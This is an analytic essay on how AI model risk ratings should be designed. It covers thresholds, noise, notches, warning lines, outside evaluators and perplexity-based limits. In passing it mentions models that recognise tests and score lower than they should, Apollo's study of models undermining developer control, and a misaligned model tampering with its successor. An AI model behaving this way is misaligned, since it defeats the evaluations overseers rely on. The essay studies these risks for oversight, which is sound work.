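Organisations often measure something finely and then publish only a coarse label. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) gives the example of the American Energy Star label. A third party has to measure how much electricity an appliance uses, but the label shows only that the appliance meets a standard. There are good arguments for withholding the exact figure, but all of them depend on conditions that ratings of AI models meet only in part.

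### A few actions need only a few labels

A developer with few possible actions needs few labels, like a shopper who only wants to avoid red foods. If the developer releases a model as usual when its risk score is below 50, adds stronger safeguards from 50 to 80, and holds the model back above 80, three labels are enough for its decision.

Other readers have different stakes, though. A hospital might accept a model only if it scores below 60, and a power company only if it scores below 30. The hospital can't tell which yellow models qualify, and the power company can't tell which green ones do, even though the developer has the scores.

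One reply is to give each decision its own cut-off. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked a group of experts in September and October 2024 whether there should be several thresholds with different roles and metrics. Their average answer was 1.13 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). But a single rating that included everyone's cut-offs would need more bands. The developer, the hospital and the power company need lines at 30, 50, 60 and 80, which make five bands, and ten readers with two lines each could need 21. At that point, publishing the score would be simpler. The argument justifies a few levels for each decision, so it suits a company's internal release rule much better than a public rating.

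### Tests too noisy for fine grades

A fine scale can imply distinctions that a test cannot make. Suppose models' true abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a test has a standard error of 4 points. The test will put about 6% of models in the wrong band if the scale has three equal bands, and about 29% if it has ten. A rater who wants correct labels will therefore prefer three bands.

Errors on the ten-band scale are smaller, though, because nearly all of them put a model just one narrow band away from the correct one. A reader who sees "62, give or take 4" doesn't need bands. Most of the surveyed experts wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty (1.38), and participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment made better decisions when they knew the probabilities.

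The best argument for having only a few levels is that nobody knows the true margin of error for an AI model's score. Random noise is easy to calculate, but weak elicitation or a model that recognises the test can lower a score by an unknown amount. "62, give or take 4" would be more misleading than a vague word. The experts in the survey agreed that the limitations of today's tests make capability thresholds hard to set, although those from private companies agreed less (0.67) than the others (1.46). But a coarse label hides this error without correcting it. It would be better to publish the score and say that it is a lower bound, as OpenAI does for Astra.

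Having few levels may also make dishonesty easier to spot. Marginal Revolution's *When is coarse grading better?* (2018) points out that people would notice if too many one-star Michelin restaurants suddenly had three stars, whereas nobody could say whether a restaurant with 73 points out of 100 deserved 67. This is true of large lies, but a coarse scale rewards small lies more, because two extra points can change the label of a case near a cutoff, as they did for students in New York.

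### A line to make promises about

Developers make some safety promises before the dangerous model exists. A promise to add safeguards "when the model becomes more dangerous" is easy to put off, because there will always be a slightly more dangerous model later. If the promise is tied to a threshold, it takes effect at a particular moment, and staff and outsiders can ask whether the company kept it.

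Anthropic says its policy worked this way. The company had to meet its ASL-3 standard before it could release certain models, which pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers to block dangerous biological and chemical content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version in 2023, and California, New York and the EU have since started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But the thresholds didn't create the wider agreement about risk that Anthropic had hoped for, partly because its models ended up in the "zone of ambiguity".

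This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and nobody can know what it would have done without thresholds. It might have built the classifiers anyway, out of concern about misuse or its reputation. The other companies also had their own reasons, since Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit that same autumn. Still, the account is plausible, and Anthropic is frank about what failed.

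Promises about many safeguards need a line, because a classifier either screens a model's answers or doesn't, and a company either releases a model or holds it back. Spending on security could instead rise smoothly with the score. A stronger objection to having only a few levels is that drawing a line doesn't require anyone to hide the score. OpenAI published Astra's biology scores next to its lines, so readers could see both how far the model was from each line and what the company had promised.

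Lines may not be the only way to force progress, either. Anthropic's February 2026 policy added a roadmap of public goals, which the company hopes will have a similar effect. It will grade itself against these goals but doesn't treat them as binding. The surveyed experts liked capability thresholds as a signal for extra safeguards (1.21). They were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold, defined by the probability and severity of harm, should trigger a strict rule such as a ban on release, mainly because estimates of risk are unreliable.

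### Grades that make people work harder

A coarse scale can also motivate the people being graded. In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) found that when students care mainly about their rank in class, letter grades often make them work harder than exact scores do.

Suppose a class has a strong student who always scores between 70 and 100 and a weak student who always scores between 40 and 69. Each gets 1 for beating the other, 0 for a tie and −1 for losing, less 0.2 if they work. If the teacher announces exact scores, the strong student wins whatever either of them does, so neither has any reason to work.

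Now the teacher gives an A for 85 or more, a B for 55 to 84 and a C for anything lower. The students' chances are as follows.

| | If the student works | If the student doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 60% A, 40% B | 10% A, 90% B |
| Weak student | 90% B, 10% C | 20% B, 80% C |

The two students tie when both get a B. If the weak student works, the strong one ties 36% of the time by working (0.4 × 0.9) and 81% of the time by not working (0.9 × 0.9), so the strong student gains 0.45 by working. If the strong student works, the weak one ties 36% of the time by working and 8% of the time by not working (0.4 × 0.2), so the weak student gains 0.28 by working. Both gains are larger than the 0.2 lost to effort, so both students work.

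This also explains why the paper finds that the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top students. If a strong student who worked were certain of an A, the weak student could never tie and would give up. The strong student would then face little competition and could stop working too.

These grades are meant to motivate students, and they do so by disguising scores that the teacher knows, as *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (2016) points out. Later theory also found that simple schemes are best for effort. *Sorting and Grading* (2022) finds that one of two simple rules always produces the most effort, and that the better rule depends on students' average ability. In a strong school, nearly everyone who works should pass, so that failing suggests idleness. In a weak school, a pass should be hard enough to show that the student worked.

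Evidence from Wellesley College in Massachusetts points the other way. In 2014 the college made all first-semester courses pass-fail, but teachers kept recording letter grades privately. *Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2022) found that first-semester students' grades fell by 0.13 points on a four-point scale, or 23% of a standard deviation. Students had also moved towards science and mathematics courses, which grade more harshly, but this explained less than 0.01 points of the drop. The researchers had no direct measure of effort, but after testing several other explanations they concluded that students were probably working less.

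Wellesley's pass-fail scheme differed from the one in the theory because a D was enough to pass. Few students were in danger of failing, and an A looked the same as a D on the official transcript. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single easy cut-off than against having few levels.

Coarse grades would motivate AI developers to improve safety only if developers cared about their safety rank, extra effort made their models safer rather than just improving test results, and the top grade was hard to get even for a careful company. A grade for the quality of safeguards might meet these conditions. Labels such as High and Critical don't, because they rate how dangerous a model's abilities are, so a developer would have to make its model more dangerous to get a higher rating.

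### Getting more makers to take the test

Harbaugh and Rasmusen defend coarse labels even when the only aim is to inform the public. Their argument depends on makers being free to refuse the test.

In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each maker knows its own product's quality, and buyers value a product at the quality they expect. Suppose the test costs the maker 0.4 in the same units. If the tester publishes exact scores, the maker of a product with quality 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 by taking the test. It would earn the same without the test, because 0.4 is also the average quality of all the products below 0.8. Makers of worse products don't take the test.

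If the tester instead publishes only a pass for quality above 0.5, products that pass have an average quality of 0.75 and the others average 0.25. A pass is worth the difference of 0.5, which is more than the test costs, so every maker above 0.5 applies. A third scheme gives a pass to middling products and exact scores to the best. The table shows the average squared error of buyers' quality estimates under each scheme.

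| What the tester publishes | Who applies if the test costs 0.4 | Error if it costs 0.4 | Error if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Above 0.8 | 0.043 | 0.0007 |
| Pass at 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Pass, with exact scores for the best | Above 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |

When the test is expensive, pass-fail results have half the error of exact scores because more makers take part. When the test is cheap, exact scores are about 30 times more accurate. The two are equally good when the test costs about 0.315.

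The economists prove that when testing is voluntary and costly, exact scores alone are never the best choice. The best scheme is either pass-fail or a pass grade with exact scores for the highest results, unless buyers already have different expectations of different makers. In that case several grades can be best, because a silver rating may be worth paying for only if the maker has a poor reputation.

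Real labels fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, only five had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. In 2005 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on its compulsory energy label with stars. The commission tested the idea and found that consumers learned most from the exact expected energy cost.

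The theory could apply to outside testing of AI models, where testers often depend on the developer's cooperation. A developer might give testers access if they promised to report only whether its model was below a threshold. But buyers would also have to think worse of untested models, or developers would have little reason to volunteer. The theory doesn't support coarse labels where the law requires testing, because developers can't refuse to be tested.

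Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for having few grades doesn't cover a developer that rates its own models either, because they assume that the tester wants the public to be well informed. They cite other research showing that a college can improve its graduates' job prospects by giving strong and weak students the same grades. A developer has a similar motive to put a barely acceptable model in the same band as a safe one.

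### When a notch is worth its cost

Economists generally dislike notches, and Sallee and Slemrod know of only one defence, by Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen in 1985. Blinder and Rosen considered a government that wants people to buy or do more of something useful but can't use a complicated schedule of payments. Their simulations showed that a single notch can achieve more for its cost than a flat subsidy, because it doesn't waste money on people whose behaviour would hardly change.

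Suppose ten farmers plant trees that benefit everyone. Five of them like to plant 10 trees a year and five like to plant 4. Planting d more trees than they like costs them d²/2 dollars. A subsidy of $1 a tree leads each farmer to plant one more, so the government pays $80 for 80 trees, only 10 of which are extra. A $3 bonus for planting at least 12 trees leads the five keen farmers to plant two more each, at a cost to them of $2. The others would have to plant eight more, which would cost them more than the bonus, so they still plant 4. The government gets the same 10 extra trees for $15.

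However, the bonus raises the farmers' own total costs from $5 to $10, which is the usual drawback of a notch. The defence applies to AI only if a government pays developers for safety, for example with a bonus for meeting a security standard. Most proposals require safeguards instead of paying for them, so there is little public money to save.

Another argument for having few levels is that a strict cut-off pushes firms to change their recipes. In the Chilean cereal study's simulations, the stricter sugar cut-off reduced sugar intake by a further 38% compared with the cut-off that gave shoppers the most information, and made the benefit to consumers 20% larger.

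Barahona and colleagues also found that Chile's single-cutoff label delivered only 8% of the benefit that shoppers would get from knowing exactly what was in every cereal. A tax on each gram of sugar would reduce sugar by 31% more than the best label, but consumers would gain almost 30% less because they would pay the tax. In the model, the tax does better the more harm sugar causes beyond what shoppers' mistaken beliefs explain, such as medical costs that other people pay.

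Most of the harm that capability thresholds are meant to prevent falls on people who never used the model, so, going by the cereal results, a charge that rises with the danger would be better. But nobody can measure danger the way a chemist measures sugar, so a strict line with safeguards attached may be the best available substitute, though this has little to do with any advantage of notches.

### Crude lines as a first filter

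A crude threshold does less harm when crossing it leads only to a test. In autumn 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed using training compute to choose which models to test for dangerous capabilities, then restricting models based only on the results. It suggested a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below that expected for GPT-5. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise the threshold.

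The main benefit is lower cost. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 50 of them are above the compute threshold, and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million, while testing only those 50 would cost $25 million. Companies that can afford to train the largest models can also afford the tests, so small companies would be spared the expense. Regulators also know a model's compute before its release, but learn how many users it has only afterwards.

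A training-compute threshold for deciding which models to test should be set low, because testing a harmless model unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous one untested. The threshold works only while capability follows training compute. Transformer discusses OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that suggested training compute might matter less in future. The proposed remedy is to count other kinds of compute as well, or to include any model as capable as those above the threshold. Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". It is also partly circular, because someone would have to test the smaller models to know how capable they were.

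The article was about catching dangerous capabilities when they first appear, and it left open whether thresholds should later fall as smaller models acquire the same abilities. That question is more pressing now that OpenAI treats its leading models as High for biology, because a threshold that rises with the largest models won't catch the smaller ones that follow.

In the 2024 survey, experts outside private companies mostly supported using compute to decide which models need a closer look (0.79), while those in private companies slightly opposed it (−0.17). Experts widely agreed that compute alone should never be the basis for deciding whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20).

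### How many thresholds experts wanted

Schuett and colleagues published a survey in August 2025. They invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. These are the average answers on the number of thresholds.

| There should be | Average answer (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| A single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| A single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
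| Two risk thresholds, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
| At least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| More than two tiers of risk threshold | 0.50 |
| Several tiers of capability threshold | 0.90 |

In other questions, the experts supported a line above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). Between the two, they thought developers should add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Together these answers describe a three-colour rating, yet the experts were neutral when asked whether there should be exactly those two lines. Perhaps some of them wanted more. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with having two tiers, and about a quarter gave the same answer about having more than two. Several wrote that the right number depends on the circumstances.

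The answers are opinions from two years ago, and only 116 people completed the survey. They give little support for a single line and don't clearly show whether two are enough.

A few levels are enough for rating AI models in any of these situations:

- Everyone who relies on the label is choosing between the same few actions and would switch at about the same scores.
- The label only selects models for closer testing, and regulators keep the line low enough to catch the dangerous ones.
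- Developers are free to refuse an outside test, and would refuse it if the tester published exact results.

Even then, an independent reviewer needs to see the scores behind the labels, because otherwise a rater could slightly adjust a model's score to change its label without anyone noticing.

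## Ratings that keep more information and are harder to game

A rater who turns a score into a colour still has the score, so the easiest fix is to publish both. Epoch AI publishes scores with uncertainty intervals for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The true figure could be about 4.4 points higher but only 2.5 lower, which a single "plus or minus" figure would have hidden.

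If a rating gives the score, its uncertainty and the line, a hospital that accepts only models scoring below 60 can apply its own cut-off. The distance to the line is harder to interpret, because test scores rank models but equal gaps in score needn't mean equal gaps in danger. Two extra points might reflect success on a few more routine tasks, or on the one step that novices could never manage alone. It helps to give the distance in time as well. If a developer's models gain a point a month, the successor to a model 3 points under the line will reach it in about three months.

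Publishing scores also gives information to rivals. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company hesitated before releasing one set of internal measurements for this reason. A developer can also game published scores by running ten tests and publishing only the most reassuring result, so it should name its tests before running them.

### Labels before and after safeguards

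Someone who sees a "Critical" rating on a publicly available model can't tell whether its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A second label for the remaining risk would show this, and OpenAI used one until April 2025.

The second label is harder to get right because safeguards are harder to score than abilities. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, someone who rephrases a request 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The label therefore has to specify an attacker, such as a curious user with one account or a group with several months to spend. It also stops being valid when the safeguards lapse, as Anthropic learned from the gap in its classifiers.

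Most of the gaming would move to the second label, the rating after safeguards. A developer that has built a filter is likely to think well of it, and under OpenAI's 2023 rules a medium rating after safeguards was enough for release. Publishing both labels limits the damage, because outsiders can see how much the developer claims its safeguards reduce the risk.

### Warning lines and smaller steps

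A warning threshold set below the real one gives a developer time to prepare. How far below depends on the pace of progress, how long safeguards take to build, how often the developer tests, and how noisy the tests are.

Suppose the line is 65 and models gain a point a month. The developer tests every three months and needs four months to build the safeguards. A model that scores just below the warning line goes unnoticed for another three months, so the warning line has to be at least 3 + 4 = 7 points below 65. If the standard error is 4 points and the developer wants no more than a 10% chance of being late, the warning line has to be about 5 points lower still, at 53.

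With a margin that wide, some of the safeguards will turn out to be unnecessary. A warning that covers most models also stops being informative, as with the Shanghai lab's yellow ratings for persuasion. Developers have little reason to keep a model's score just below 53 if crossing the warning line only obliges them to start work and test more often. They have more to gain by claiming that their models improve slowly or that their safeguards are quick to build, which would justify a narrower margin. Those estimates should be public, so that people can compare them with what happened.

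Smaller consequences at each line reduce the incentive to game it. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of 25 at a single line led every producer within 5 points to move to that line. Spreading the same penalty over five steps of 5, at 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, attracts only producers within √5 (about 2.2) points of each step.

| | One penalty of 25 | Five steps of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest move | 5 points | 2.2 points |
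| Producers who move | 50 | About 112 |
| Total reduction | 125 points | 125 points |
| Total cost to producers | About 417 | About 186 |

The total reduction is the same, at less than half the cost. More generally, with n equal steps, both the longest move and the total cost fall by a factor of √n.

An AI developer could widen access in stages, monitor a growing share of its agents' work, or wait longer before using a new model in its own research. Other safeguards can't be applied by degrees, since a company either releases a model's weights or doesn't. More steps also require more rules, create more thresholds to dispute, and leave no single moment when staff can ask whether the company has kept its promise. Smaller steps don't prevent weak testing either, because it takes so little effort that it is worth doing even to avoid a small penalty.

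### Labels that hold steady and labels that expire

A model whose true ability is exactly on the line will score above it in about half of its tests, so its colour will keep changing even though its ability hasn't. Thermostats avoid the same problem by turning the heating on at, say, 18 degrees and off at 20. A rating could likewise turn red at 65 and return to green only below 57.

With a standard error of 4, a red model with a true ability of 65 would then have a 2% chance of turning green at each test. The rule also removes most of the benefit of rerunning tests. With a single line, a model half a standard error above it had a 67% chance of getting at least one green in three tries. Once the model was red under the new rule, that chance would fall to about 2%.

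The drawback is that a mistaken red lasts longer. A model with a true ability of 60 that turned red by bad luck would need more than four further tests, on average, to get back to green. Two models with the same score can also have different colours because one was red before. A developer could escape the rule by releasing an updated model under a new name, with no history, so a successor should inherit its predecessor's colour until its own test results justify a different one.

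Stale labels need an end date, like the ones on US terrorism alerts since 2011. Some events should end a label early:

- someone connects the model to new tools or trains it further
- many more people get access to it, or it gets access to more sensitive systems
- someone publishes a reliable way round its safeguards
- someone steals its weights

How people treat a model after its label expires matters more than the expiry date. A developer that expects a bad result has a reason to let the label expire if it then disappears, but has a reason to test again if everyone treats an unrated model as red. The developer could still rush the test to meet the deadline, as Anthropic's teams did when they had to test every three months, or argue that a change was too small to count as an event.

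The first test also has to come early enough to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A label issued on release day would also come too late to prevent the serious damage that, as Apollo points out, a misaligned model could do inside the company that built it, for example by tampering with its successor.

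### More tests, some of them secret

Developers can game a known test by training a model on similar questions, or by leaving out only the knowledge that the test covers. Using several tests of the same danger makes this harder, and keeping the tests undisclosed makes it even harder.

However, more tests give a harmless model more chances to fail. Suppose a model's true ability is one standard error below the line on each of five tests. If the errors are independent, it has a 58% chance of scoring over the line on at least one of them. Requiring two scores over the line for a red rating cuts the chance of a red to 18%, and a model whose true ability is one standard error above the line on each test would still get a red more than 99% of the time. This rule works only if the tests measure much the same ability. If each covers a different route to harm, one score over the line may be enough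 for a red rating.

Outsiders can't check whether secret tests are any good. The tests also don't stay secret for long, because the developer can keep a copy of any question an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's own servers. Each question is therefore safe to use only once, unless the developer agrees not to look at it. A model that recognises tests in general may also recognise a new one.

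### Outside evaluators

These measures do little good if the company that wants to release the model also runs the tests, writes the label and decides what to publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more freedom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and requires, among other things, that evaluators have expertise in how tests go wrong and hold no equity in the company.

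A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. METR's staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Under the earlier arrangement, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report.

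OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive people, manipulate them or cheat on tasks. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

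OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will study at least one. This is a serious gap, because outsiders knew least in the weeks before Astra's release, when OpenAI was already using it internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

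Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. That right soon proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might have left it unable to reach a conclusion.

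OpenAI's terms fall well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

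These evaluators can publish criticism, but the companies still choose the labels. Even an evaluator that refuses payment isn't fully independent, because it needs the company to give it access. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not yet settled the details with OpenAI, so it will write its first report while it needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. A company could also replace a critical evaluator with a gentler one. A regulator that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove both problems, but it would require a new bureaucracy hiring from a small pool of experts.

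### Written risk reports

A company can also replace the rating with a written argument. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026 by making regular risk reports part of its policy. Each report must explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and its safeguards fit together, then assess the overall risk. It also covers any gap between what Anthropic does and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic can remove text for legal reasons or to protect privacy, public safety or its intellectual property. In some circumstances it must appoint outside reviewers, who see all or nearly all of the report.

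A written argument keeps information that a colour loses, including how unsure its writers are. Critics can also check it. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had described the survey rather than publishing only a green label.

However, reports are long and hard to compare. If one company calls its model's risk "very low" and another calls its own "low", the second model could easily be the safer one. Companies also choose which dangers to discuss. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a short list may only mean that nobody looked for more. A common template with the same scenarios and the same questions about each would help, but companies would soon learn to tailor their reports to it.

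Reports are also easier to slant than numbers. A developer can spend ten pages on the reassuring evidence and one sentence on an unfavourable result without writing anything false.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The opposite approach is to replace the label with one number on a continuous scale. Pachocki suggested one in November 2026, proposing that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

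Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers then show it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose four tokens in a row had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Taking log2(1/probability) converts these to 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, and their average, 2, is the model's loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 2² = 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

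Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute as a basis for limits, because perplexity also falls when developers find better training methods. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. First, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to his figures, as reported by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5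 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

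Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a limit would miss. It estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

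A continuous scale can also hide change, as a wide colour band does. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, because almost all of the progress came from later training. Someone who followed perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. He adds that scores are hard to compare between companies, which split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

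Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur. A less obvious trick would be to make a model give one token in every hundred a probability 1,024 times too low. This adds 10 bits to the loss on those tokens, or 0.1 bits on average across all tokens, and raises a perplexity of 4 to 4.3.

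They think skilled auditors could catch most of these tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to reveal what the developer had hidden. They also expect real disputes about what counts as gaming, for instance when a company has other reasons to change how it splits text into tokens. Even so, they consider perplexity harder to game than a written safety case and support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme. They also worry that companies would keep finding better training methods during the limit and then use them all at once when it ended.

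A finer scale therefore doesn't remove gaming. A limit on perplexity still creates two bands with a notch between them, however precise the measurement is. Replacing the limit with a charge that rises smoothly would remove the notch but not the incentive to game the score. In the earlier model, with a charge of 1 per point, each producer cuts its score by 1/(2a) points, where a measures how hard the score is to change. When a is 1, the cut is half a point. If faking makes a as low as 0.01, the cut is 50 points, and every producer has a reason to fake, including those far from the limit.

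### A specimen label

Imagine a model called Heron, rated for its ability to break into computer networks. It scores 62, with a standard error of 4, and the line is 65. Green allows normal release, and red requires safeguards first. A bare label for Heron would be one word:

| Model | Cyber offence |
|---|---|
| Heron | Green |

A fuller label could look like this.

| Heron, cyber offence | |
|---|---|
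| Capability | **Red, as a precaution** |
| Risk after safeguards | Green while filters and account checks are running; red if the weights leak |
| Score | 62, standard error 4 |
| Line | 65, which is 3 points or about three months of progress away |
| Chance that true ability is over the line | 23%; this developer treats anything above 10% as red |
| Likely direction of error | Too low, because Heron recognised some of the tests |
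| Warning line | 53, crossed by the previous model |
| Tests | Five, named in advance except for two secret ones |
| Checked by | An outside evaluator, who reran three tests and scored Heron at 63 |
| Returns to green | After a score below 57 |
| Expires | 5 March 2027, or earlier if Heron gets new tools, further training or wider access, or if someone publishes a way round its safeguards |
| Reasoning | The developer's latest risk report |

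The colour changes because borderline models have a calculated 23% chance of a false green, which is too high when a false green is nine times as bad as a false red. Most readers will stop after the first two rows, so those rows have to make sense on their own.

The developer could still cheat, most easily by understating the standard error. If it reported 2 instead of 4, Heron's chance of being over the line would fall from 23% to 7%, and Heron would be rated green again with the same score. An evaluator who reran the tests several times could catch this, because the results would vary more than expected with a standard error of 2.
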